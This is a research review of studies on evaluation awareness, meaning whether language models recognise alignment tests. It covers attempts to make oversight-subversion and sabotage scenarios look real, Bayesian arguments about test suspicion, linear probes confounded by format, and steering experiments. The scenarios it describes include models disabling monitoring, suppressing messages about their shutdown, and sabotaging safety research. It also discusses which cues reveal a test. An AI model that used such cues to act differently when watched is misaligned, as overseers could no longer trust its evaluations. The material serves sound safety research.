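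These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model in which his group saw such remarks arise spontaneously, and that OpenAI's o3 then showed more signs. Heidari and colleagues report that by 2026 an outside evaluator had declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

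### Rewriting the scenarios

In May 2025, Ivanov and Kadochnikov tried to make the oversight subversion scenarios look real to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a typical scenario, the model finds an internal memo showing that management's priority differs from the one in its system prompt. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it acts against management's wishes, and that it can edit the file that configures the monitoring.

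Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both judge and editor in an automated rewriting pipeline. The judge read a scenario and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was an evaluation. P(eval) is this estimate, not the share of questions to which the model answers "evaluation". The editor then received the scenario and the judge's reasoning, which listed the features that suggested an evaluation. It rewrote the text to remove those features, but had to keep the conflict between the two goals and the information about the monitoring. Finally, the judge scored the new version.

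This did not work. After three to five rounds, the scenarios had changed so much that they barely functioned as tests, and the judge was as confident as before. Ivanov and Kadochnikov then gave the editor four more specific jobs:

- It doubled the length of the scenarios twice, from 2,000–3,000 tokens to 8,000–12,000, by adding documents and irrelevant chatter, in the hope that the conflict would stand out less.
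- It had the user change the goal midway, because two changes of objective might look less like a test than one.
- It rephrased explicit dilemmas as softer trade-offs.
- It made the writing more human, with less formality, more jargon and occasional typos.

| What the judge read | P(eval) |
|---|---|
| Original scenarios | 0.90–0.98 |
| Scenarios rewritten from the judge's reasons | 0.90–0.98 |
| All four edits combined, two rounds | 0.80–0.90 |
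| Further rewriting, four to five rounds | about 0.75–0.80 |
| The researchers' own real prompts for agents | mostly 0.10–0.35 |

The score levelled off after four or five rounds, and Ivanov and Kadochnikov left those versions out of their main results because they no longer worked as tests. They published scores only for the four edits together, so the experiment does not show what any single edit contributed. The typos may account for most of the effect or none of it, and one edit may have partly offset another.

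Taking the middle of each range, P(eval) fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but the odds in favour of a test fell by more than half, from about 16 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A commenter who had worked on similar measurements added that recent Claude models tended to give scores of 0.7 to 0.9 to any environment they found unrealistic, and 0.1 to 0.3 once it became realistic enough, though this impression came from only a couple of environments. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way, the edits may have brought the scenarios close to the point where the score would suddenly drop.

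Researchers at Anthropic have since criticised this kind of rating as hard to interpret, because it is unclear how well calibrated the models are. The order of the scores is more reliable evidence than their size. The edited scenarios scored as somewhat more realistic than the originals but much less realistic than actual prompts.

The judge's explanations were mostly about the task. It mentioned the contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions in 97% of cases, and threats against the AI in 89%. But it also mentioned monitoring tools and suspicious technical details in 83%, and the artificial arrangement of embedded documents and emails in 74%. A better-built scenario might avoid some of these last two kinds of cue.

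A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of what influenced it. Ivanov later said that when he asked models a second time why a prompt looked like an evaluation, they cited completely different signs. The editor may therefore have spent several rounds removing features that had little effect on the verdict.

### Dropping the conflict

According to the comments under the post, Ivanov and Kadochnikov also ran the editor without telling it to preserve the moral dilemma, and the judge then no longer classified the scenario as an evaluation.

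The editor's style alone was not enough to make the judge see a test, because the same kind of editor wrote the versions without the conflict, and these passed as real. This helps to rule out the explanation that the editor's writing gave the scenarios away. Some commenters had suspected this because models tend to recognise text from their own family, and a model that is thinking about tests might produce text that sounds like one.

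The observation is still much weaker evidence than a cue ablation. The reply contains no scores or count of scenarios. An editor that is free to drop the conflict will probably also drop the threat of shutdown and the memo about management's priorities, since they have little purpose without a disagreement. A cleaner test would keep the memo, the monitoring and the threat, and change only management's priority to match the system prompt. It would also need a paraphrased control that keeps the conflict.

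The commenter's point about clustered scores also applies here. If scores fall sharply once a scenario becomes realistic enough, a large drop after removing the conflict does not show that the conflict mattered more than everything else combined. The conflict could have been one of several strong cues, and removing another might have had the same effect.

Even so, the observation leaves test designers with a dilemma, because making the model's goal agree with management's makes the scenario believable but removes what the test is supposed to measure. An oversight subversion test measures whether a model will disable its monitoring to pursue a goal that management does not share. If the goals agree, the model has no such reason to touch the monitoring, and leaving the file alone shows nothing about scheming. Softening the conflict weakens the test in the same way, though less, because good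 behaviour under a slight disagreement is poor evidence about behaviour under a serious one.

Taking the task from real conversations avoids this problem only for situations that users bring to the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models write the next reply in conversations from ChatGPT. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. Developers therefore still have to invent rare conflicts to learn how a model responds to them.

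### Why suspicion can be sound reasoning

Another commenter suggested that models may treat any high-stakes situation or serious moral dilemma as probably a test, even when they notice nothing artificial about it. At present they would usually be right. Ivanov replied that this explanation fitted the results.

The low scores for real prompts do not count against this view. As a further comment pointed out, many real prompts are easy to classify because they would be useless as evaluations. A request for help with a routine bug, for example, would not test for scheming. The experiment compared high-stakes tests with ordinary real work and included no high-stakes real conversations, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a prompt looking fake from the effect of its situation being rare.

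Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after one has seen some evidence, shows why the inference can be sound. For a conversation that contains a dilemma,

P(test | dilemma) = P(dilemma | test) × P(test) / [P(dilemma | test) × P(test) + P(dilemma | real) × P(real)]

Suppose that a model has a million conversations, that 1% of them are tests, and that a fifth of the tests contain a serious dilemma. The probability that a conversation with such a dilemma is a test then depends on how often real conversations contain one.

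| Conversations | Tests | Real | Share that are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| With a dilemma, if 1 in 10,000 real conversations has one | 2,000 | 99 | 95% |
| With a dilemma, if 1 in 100 real conversations has one | 2,000 | 9,900 | 17% |

In the second row, a model that concludes "this is probably a test" is right 95% of the time, however convincing the files and users are. The figures are invented, but it is plausible that such situations are rare in real use. Williams and colleagues say that stress tests cover situations that are very unlikely to occur in production traffic, which is OpenAI's term for real use.

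The same calculation shows how little realistic surroundings can achieve. In the second row, the odds in favour of a test are about 20 to 1. Suppose that 90% of real conversations with a dilemma include a convincing codebase, but only 30% of the corresponding tests do. Seeing a convincing codebase then divides the odds by three, and the probability of a test falls from 95% to 87%. If developers improve all their tests until 90% have a convincing codebase, the codebase no longer distinguishes tests from real use. A well-informed model should then return to 95%, because better construction can only remove evidence of a test, not supply evidence that the situation is real.

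One commenter suggested that a model ordinarily assumes it is almost certainly not in a test, but that a probe question about evaluations raises its starting estimate to something like 50%. If a cue is ten times as common in tests as in real use, it raises a starting estimate of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores above 0.9 are therefore compatible with much weaker suspicion when nobody asks.

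A model that is equally suspicious in tests and in real use still gives accurate test results. Souly and colleagues expect suspicion to be about equally common in both when they contain the same tasks, because the tasks themselves would cause it. Ivanov similarly considers suspicion in real use an acceptable by-product, as long as models cannot tell real use from tests.

This reassurance may not last. Once companies regularly give models high-stakes work, real dilemmas become more common, and the third row of the table describes the situation better than the second. A model that has learned that such dilemmas can be real would take them seriously, and tests of earlier, more suspicious models would not predict its behavior well. A real dilemma may also come with evidence that no simulation contains, such as weeks of earlier work on the same project.

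### How much conflicts and threats change what models mention

The rewriting experiment never varied the conflict by itself, but Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute did in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features independently and at random, including whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' and whether it faced replacement. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome.

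The researchers mainly studied misconduct, but they also counted how often Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted. Goal conflicts and threats generally made such mentions more likely, as the task view predicts, but at most doubled the odds, which would raise a rate of 20% to 33%. The researchers had expected a larger effect because the environments often discussed the conflict or threat over several paragraphs. Hints that humans would review the model's actions, and changes to whether misconduct would succeed, had effects of similar size.

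These effects are far smaller than the Bayesian example would suggest. In that example, a dilemma was 2,000 times as common in tests as in real conversations, so seeing one should have multiplied the odds of a test by 2,000. Either the models do not reason this way, or their remarks reveal little of what they suspect. Redundant cues could also have reduced the effects. Every environment contained an opportunity for misconduct, and the threat was often still present when the conflict was absent, so a model could have grounds for suspicion under nearly every setting.

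The result counts against a simple version of the task view, in which the conflict is the only feature that gives a test away. It also fits Ivanov and Kadochnikov's limited success with longer prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant material in the environments, which had only modest effects on mentions of testing, in two of the three models.

A dilemma may be enough to reveal a test, but tests without one can be just as easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99.99% of those from scheming tests as evaluations, along with 100% of those from SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems, and 99.93% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

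The difference between scheming tests and real use is even larger in what the model wrote unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations. This fits the high-stakes explanation, though scheming tests and everyday conversations also differ in many other ways.

If a model treats high stakes as a sign of testing, it should sometimes mistake a real emergency for an evaluation, so the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified are a more direct check. Williams and colleagues report that these largely involved users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which resemble tests but are not dangerous. But their observation is anecdotal, and if real dilemmas are as rare as the explanation assumes, they would make up only a tiny part of the mistakes even if the model misjudged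 every one.

### LURE and the case for hiding the task

Ivanov's later work is also the main reply to the pessimistic reading of his first experiment. He published LURE, a set of alignment evaluations designed to reduce evaluation awareness. He describes them as scheming evaluations and says he made them indistinguishable from production data. If so, a test can give a model a chance to scheme without the task revealing that it is a test, and the dilemma from 2025 was a limitation of one family of scenarios.

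How much the task gives away depends on what the evaluations ask of the model and which real conversations they are compared with. A model might not recognise a small temptation in a long coding job as a test, but still recognise a threat to shut it down as one. In that case, developers could hide tests of minor misconduct but not tests of the extreme conflicts that worry them most. Ivanov does not identify the judge or the measure behind the word "indistinguishable", so the remark is better evidence that hiding the task is possible than of how reliably it works.

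His experience also suggests that the surroundings still matter when the task is a test of alignment. He finds conversations much easier to make realistic than agentic tests, and text-only agentic tests easier than those in which the model uses the internet or navigates a computer screen. If the task alone determined whether a model recognized a test, it should make little difference how much of the world the designer has to imitate.

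## The view that the measurements mostly detect format

The views about surroundings and tasks both assume that the measurements detect whether a model recognizes a test. Some researchers doubt this. Many studies draw their evaluation examples from exams with lettered options and their real-use examples from loosely written chats. A measure that responds only to layout can separate the two even if the model has drawn no conclusion about whether it is being tested.

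Few people send an assistant multiple-choice questions, so a model has some reason to take one for a test. The objection is to studies that can't distinguish this inference from a representation of the layout alone. A model has to represent lettered options to choose among them, whether or not it considers that the question might be a test.

### How format gets into a linear probe

Linear probes are especially open to this objection because their direction is usually a difference between two averages:

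w = (mean activation on test prompts) − (mean activation on deployment prompts)

A prompt's score is again a dot product, and this time tests score high. But w contains every average difference between the groups, including those the researchers did not intend.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a test and 0 for real use, and the second is 3 for exam layout and 0 for chat layout. Training on exam questions and ordinary chats gives w = (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3). If tests and real use both come in the two layouts equally often, the averages are (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so the layout cancels out and w = (1, 0).

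| Prompt | Activation | Score with w = (1, 3) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in exam layout | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Test in chat layout | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Real use in exam layout | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Real use in chat layout | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe with w = (1, 3) always scores exam questions above ordinary chats, so its AUROC on those two groups is 1. But it also scores a user's question in exam layout far above a test in chat layout. A study that compares only exam questions with ordinary chats would not reveal this.

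### Nguyen and colleagues' linear probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They prepared six training datasets, two of them from the same source, and used each to build a linear probe for every layer, giving 480 probes. For each dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a collection of prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829.

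Nguyen and colleagues chose a linear probe for the rest of their work. They trained it on 203 questions about whether the model was being evaluated, using activations from the answer letter. Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The two versions have the same layout, which protects the probe fairly well against learning format instead. The probe reached 0.816 on SAD, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, 0.598 for one that counted special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and did not simply exploit spurious correlations.

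But their baselines rule out only two crude features, and SAD's testing and deployment prompts also differ in format. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël points out that the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier using only the words in each prompt separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. This classifier had an advantage because, unlike the linear probe, it was trained on labelled SAD prompts. Still, the probe's score of 0.816 is weak evidence that a model recognises tests, because vocabulary alone separates the two groups almost perfectly.

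Nguyen and colleagues also trained linear probes on questions about whether simple factual statements were true, which have nothing to do with evaluation. There is further reason for doubt because the best of these probes reached 0.795 on SAD, nearly as high as the one trained on questions about being evaluated.

The researchers also used their chosen linear probe to check whether existing deception tests look inauthentic. The share of prompts it classified as tests varied widely.

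| Deception test | What the prompts contain | Classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | Short situations that reward lying | 37% |
| Roleplaying | Short scenes in which a character could lie | 81% |
| Sandbagging | Knowledge questions, with instructions to hide some abilities | 94% |
| Insider Trading | Transcripts of an automated trader that has used inside information | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues took the high rates as a sign that such tests already look artificial to models. Format could account for some of these high rates. Their example from the sandbagging set is a multiple-choice question with a prescribed answer format, and they noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more structured elements. Real user requests that resembled maths problems, such as one to find the least common values in a list, were also classified as tests.

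But layout does not explain everything. The role-plays and the AI Liar prompts are both short scenes in plain prose, yet their rates differ by 44 percentage points. Within the sandbagging and insider trading sets, conversations tended to look more like tests when the model had deceived someone than when it had been honest. Deceptive and honest versions of the same scenario should have much the same layout, so this difference probably comes from their content. Nguyen and colleagues say the difference needs more investigation.

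### Crossing format with context

To separate the two explanations, researchers need tests that look like chats and real requests that look like exams. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled both. The resulting dataset has four groups of prompts, which cross context (test or real use) with format (exam layout or free-form text):

- The tests in exam layout came from MMLU, from ARC, a set of school science questions, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.
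- The free-form tests were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about conversations.
- The free-form real prompts were users' opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
- The real prompts in exam layout were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten.

Devbunova first had DeepSeek-V3 sort the user messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, in order to leave out those that would not fit an exam template. The model then turned the rest into four-option questions or structured word problems. For the four-option questions, it was instructed to preserve the user's intent, avoid indicating a correct answer and add no mention of evaluation. It also produced a free-form version of the messages in an impersonal academic tone, and a version with both that tone and the exam layout.

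Devbunova controlled for length separately because the exam questions had a median of 248 characters and the user messages had a median of 113. She divided the range of exam question lengths into 30 bins and drew as many user messages from each bin as there were exam questions in it. This left two groups of 1,076 prompts each, with similar lengths between the groups. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the prompts in these groups, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

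Devbunova used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels, to train linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. Standard training used only exam questions and free-form user messages, as earlier studies had done. Paired training used all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how many prompts the layer 24 probes classified as evaluations.

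| Prompts | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Free-form real prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real prompts in exam layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After standard training, the linear probe's classifications followed the layout in all four groups. It classified nearly all the rewritten user messages as evaluations, but none of the free-form tests. The results were almost the same in the other layers. In those that Devbunova lists, the probe classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluations.

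Academic tone had little effect. The linear probe classified about 0% of free-form user messages with an academic tone as evaluations. When the messages had both the academic tone and the exam layout, it classified 88–91% as evaluations, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. The probe was therefore responding to rigid templates rather than to tone.

A flaw in the rewrites initially hid some of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer, and the linear probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%. If the answers had made the rewrites look like tests, removing them would have lowered the share.

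The 94.5% figure is strong evidence that a standard linear probe can separate exams from chats without detecting a prompt's purpose. The result for free-form tests is less convincing. Even a careful person would see little sign that the opening line of a MuTual dialogue came from a test without the rest of the dialogue or the question about it, so a model that failed to recognise it would not be making much of a mistake.

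For the same reason, the perfect score after paired training is suspicious. Devbunova interprets it as the linear probe learning the difference in context once it could no longer rely on layout. But the training and test prompts came from the same four groups, so the probe could have learned what MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek-V3's rewriting look like without learning anything about evaluation.

The only prompts from new sources support this suspicion. Devbunova ran both linear probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. Most of these prompts are plain requests without an exam layout, so the standard linear probe behaved as expected. A linear probe that had learned to recognise evaluations in general should have identified at least some of them. It would be fairer to test paired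 training by leaving one source of tests out of the training data and then checking whether the linear probe recognises it.

The experiment also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and used only linear probes. Devbunova allows that evaluation awareness could exist in a non-linear or more distributed form, and claims only that the standard method fails to isolate it.

### Asking models about the same prompts

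The format problem might affect only linear probes, since a model that answers a question about a prompt can use whatever it knows about tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, checked this by having open-weight models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Their best model had reached 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts from the benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which format and context are correlated.

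Some models that did well on the chat transcripts were no better than chance on the crossed dataset. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models correctly classified more than 90% of the tests in exam layout but almost none of the real prompts in that layout. Across all the models, a high score on the chat transcripts did not predict a high score on the crossed dataset.

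These results extend the format view from linear probes to prompted judges, but only to fairly small ones, since the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters. Weaknesses in the dataset also affect the results. It is reasonable for a judge to call a user's question a test after DeepSeek-V3 has added four answer options, and a judge that fails to recognise a MuTual line has had almost no evidence to use. A prompted judge may also react to which model wrote a text.

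The unprompted remarks of larger models are harder to explain by format. In Apollo Research's scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked on a memo and on whether it would stick to its instructions, neither of which has an obvious connection to exam layout.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the smaller models also recognize evaluations internally, regardless of format. They trained linear probes on SAD prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The rewriting reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8% when it was asked to tell evaluation from deployment, but the linear probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The researchers conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answer but not its internal distinction between the two.

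Noël's word classifier suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a linear probe could keep its high score after paraphrasing by detecting subject matter. SAD's two classes differ in subject as well as layout, and a good paraphrase preserves the subject. For example, a rewritten request for a message is still about writing something, and a rewritten question about choosing between options is still about a choice.

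### The reply from six open-weight models

Heidari and colleagues defend linear probes by training them on more carefully constructed data. In each matched pair, a user is announced in one prompt and an evaluator in the other, so the training data does not link evaluation with exam layout. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the probes still separated MASK, the honesty benchmark, from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and chat prompts differ in topic, style and length, but they think the matched pairs make it unlikely that such features dominate the probe direction.

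This controls for format in the training data but not in the test data. A model may represent the phrase "AI evaluator" partly through features that also respond to formal or carefully composed text, and those features would help separate benchmark prompts from casual chat. Heidari and colleagues' data cannot rule this out, because it has no benchmark prompts written like chats and no chats written like benchmark prompts. Scoring their directions on Devbunova's four groups would test this more directly, though still imperfectly.

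Noël measured how well a direction can score without any information about evaluation. He took matched pairs from an earlier study by Archit Manek and randomly chose which member of each pair to label as the evaluation. The resulting directions have no consistent relation to evaluation, but their scores, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5, were between 70% and 116% of those Manek had published for four Qwen models. For the largest model, the published score corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, while the directions from the randomly labeled pairs averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the prompts were formatted for the model.

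A meaningless direction can score well partly because researchers report the best of many layers, which gives it many chances to look good. The test prompts probably account for the rest, because when two groups of texts differ in many ways, many directions will separate them to some degree. Noël's figures show that an AUROC of about 0.7 needs to be compared with a stricter baseline than 0.5, but they come from other models and from SAD, so they don't show that Heidari and colleagues' results are meaningless.

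Heidari and colleagues compared their results with random directions, whose AUROC stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. The average would be 0.5 whatever the prompts, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The small spread between runs is more informative and counts in their favour. But random directions are also unrelated to style, so this control cannot show whether the direction they found is related to it.

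When they averaged the score over all the tokens of a prompt in one of their models, Nemotron 49B, the middle layers separated the honesty benchmark MASK from chat messages with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means the direction placed MASK on the deployment side. The threshold they had set using GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, also pointed the wrong way for MASK. All three benchmarks are evaluations, so a direction that tracked evaluation should put them on the same side. Their main method, which uses only the last token, did not have this problem, but it worked for Nemotron only in the earliest layers.

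Matched pairs also require a choice of wording, which can change the results. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six of announcing real use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family seemed more aware under some wordings and less aware under others, and the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but Noël repeated the test on two other families and again found both positive and negative correlations. Heidari and colleagues started from an announcement that the model is talking to an AI evaluator, and a different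 announcement might have given them different results.

### Causal tests

The causal tests are a better answer to the format view than the AUROC figures. When Heidari and colleagues added the evaluation direction to four models' activations, mentions of evaluation increased by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 rated each answer to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model openly adapted its answer to being evaluated). At the most responsive layer, the average rating rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction did not consistently lower the ratings, which were already close to zero.

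Adding the direction makes a model write about being tested, which would be hard to explain if the direction responded only to layout. So the direction probably contains some information about evaluation, but it may also contain information about style. The information about evaluation could change what the model writes, while the direction could separate benchmark prompts from chats mostly by style. The causal result therefore makes it more plausible that models represent evaluation, but it does not make the AUROC a good measure of how well they recognise it.

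Nayan and colleagues changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along an evaluation direction at three layers at once. This lowered the model's AUROC on chat transcripts by up to 0.123 and could make it label every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation. Random directions, used as a control, had neither effect. The evaluation direction therefore affects the model's classifications, but a direction for exam layout might do the same in a model that classifies prompts by layout.

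Earlier attempts had less success. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding directions from their linear probes restored less than 5% of the loss, while telling the model in one sentence that it was deployed restored 83%. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The best feature restored 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons restored about 22%. An effect from a direction labelled "evaluation" therefore means little until researchers have tried unrelated directions of the same strength.

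### Checking an edit for unintended changes

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, developed a way to find unintended changes like the answers that DeepSeek-V3 added to Devbunova's rewrites. The paper is about linear readouts of other concepts, but it shares the format view's premise that a score can predict its target perfectly and still depend on something else.

One of Klein's experiments used short biographies of surgeons and nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were of one gender and 90% of the nurses were of the other. Klein trained many linear readouts of occupation on Qwen2.5-7B's activations and compared the ones whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent. Changing only the person's gender shifted their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, so AUROC didn't show which readouts depended heavily on gender. With balanced training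 data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared, as the effect of layout does in the two-number example when both groups contain both layouts.

These results depend on the edits changing gender and nothing else. A language model wrote the edits, then that model and a second one judged them by comparing each edited text with the original. The judges saw the two texts in random order and were not told which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the gender had changed, the occupation had not, the edited text was no less fluent and there was no other major change in meaning. Separate placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, served the same purpose as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases.

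Klein then tested the judges by planting errors in edits that they had already accepted. Each judge accepted at most 10% of edits with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled text, but 52–88% of those with small factual changes. Using two judges mattered most when an edit made the opinion in a product review stronger or weaker. One judge alone accepted 58–68% of these edits, while both accepted at most 18%.

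For restaurant reviews, Klein could also compare the judges with human labels. Among the features these labels covered, 94% of the accepted edits changed only the intended one, compared with 83% of edits before filtering. But the judges also rejected half of the edits that were correct according to the human labels. Such a strict filter can leave an unrepresentative sample, such as only the texts that are easiest to edit.

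Researchers could check format edits in the same way. The judges would compare a user's message with its exam version and decide whether the request, information and difficulty had stayed the same. A placebo edit would reword the message without changing its layout. For Devbunova's dataset, the judges' comparison could have revealed the inserted answers before anyone trained a linear probe.

Some edits would probably fail however carefully a model wrote them. When Klein swapped the social groups mentioned in online comments, both judges accepted only 13% of the edits in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because changing the group changed the claim. Putting a question in exam layout can similarly change the task. A user who asks why the sky is blue wants an explanation, but the four-option version requires a letter. A cleaner comparison would start with real requests that already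 offer a choice, such as which of four laptops to buy, and present the options either in a sentence or as a lettered list.

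## What happens when the task is held fixed and only the surroundings change

In ordinary comparisons between tests and real use, the task and the surroundings usually both differ, so researchers cannot tell which one reveals the test. In a sabotage test, for example, a model does an unusual job in a simulated workplace, while the real sessions used for comparison contain routine jobs in real software. A judge that distinguishes the two may be relying on either difference.

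Separating the effect of the task from that of its surroundings requires tasks that match across test and real use. Researchers can take a real user's task, restage it in a simulation, and ask judges to tell the simulation from the original. Because the task is the same, judges who succeed must be relying on something else about the simulation. Researchers can also keep the simulation and change the task, which shows what the task contributes.

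| | Real surroundings | Simulated surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday task | Ordinary use | An everyday job, staged again |
| High-stakes task | Real conflicts and emergencies | Most alignment tests |

The surroundings view predicts that judges will easily tell ordinary use from a simulated rerun of an everyday task. The task view predicts that they will find this hard, but will still recognise an evaluation when the same simulation contains a high-stakes task. Researchers have had almost no data for the bottom left cell because records of real high-stakes work are scarce.

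### Everyday tasks in AISI's scaffold

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) filled the other three cells. To test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, they built a new scaffold on top of Petri. It imitates a version of Claude Code that Anthropic's staff might use. They routed Claude Code's traffic through a proxy, inspected the requests it sent to Anthropic, and copied its tools, its pattern of requests and its way of managing a long context. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still played the user and wrote the tool results, but it no longer had to invent the tools.

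The researchers took their examples of real use from logs of AISI staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the auditor staged those tasks in the new scaffold. The judges were Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. When the judges saw a staged session and a real one together, the early Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 62%, and most of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When asked about one transcript at a time, the judges called staged and real sessions evaluations at similar rates.

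An accuracy of 62% corresponds to a realism win rate of 38%. Standard Petri achieved only 4.6% in Kissane and colleagues' coding audits, though those audits tested reward hacking and used different real sessions. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the same work, concludes that the scaffold mostly mitigated environment-driven awareness.

A judge that finds no difference between real and simulated sessions should score close to 50%. One that scores 40% has found a difference but mixed up which group is which. Real sessions can look odd without context, so a judge might mistake a real user's half-explained request for a badly written test. Such a judge would not recognise the simulation, but a developer could in principle train it to, because it already detects a difference between the groups.

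The tasks also match only approximately, because the auditor works from a summary that leaves out the user's phrasing and much of the project's history, and has to fill in both. This should have made the staged sessions easier to spot, so it does not weaken the finding that judges struggled. The authorship of the transcripts may weaken it, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the staged ones came from whichever model was judging. An Opus judge was therefore comparing its own work with another model's. All the real sessions also came from a single organisation, AISI, and a scaffold that passes for its coding work may not pass for another organisation's.

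### Sabotage tasks in the same scaffold

The sabotage scenarios used the same scaffold with different tasks. In each, the model's task was to help adjust or monitor an AI system. The task combined a purpose, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, with an activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. In some scenarios, the AI system was the tested model itself. In some, the model also worked without a user.

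Every judge found these transcripts more test-like than the real sessions. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real work. The researchers kept the surroundings as constant as they could, and the change of task was still enough to make the simulation recognisable, as the task view predicts.

Models were also less likely to mention testing unprompted when the research had an ordinary purpose, such as improving results in mathematics, than when it concerned topics like self-preservation or whistleblowing. The early Opus 4.5 expressed more doubt about the scenario when the research might lead to the model's own replacement. Across all scenarios, this early Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures count any mention, including cases where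 the model considered that it might be in a test and then continued as though the work were real.

Souly and colleagues also ran the sabotage scenarios in the original version of Petri, keeping the task the same but changing the scaffold. In side-by-side comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged the transcripts from the new scaffold less test-like 74% of the time. When judges assessed transcripts one at a time, however, they called those from the new scaffold evaluations only slightly less often than those from the original Petri, and the rate stayed high.

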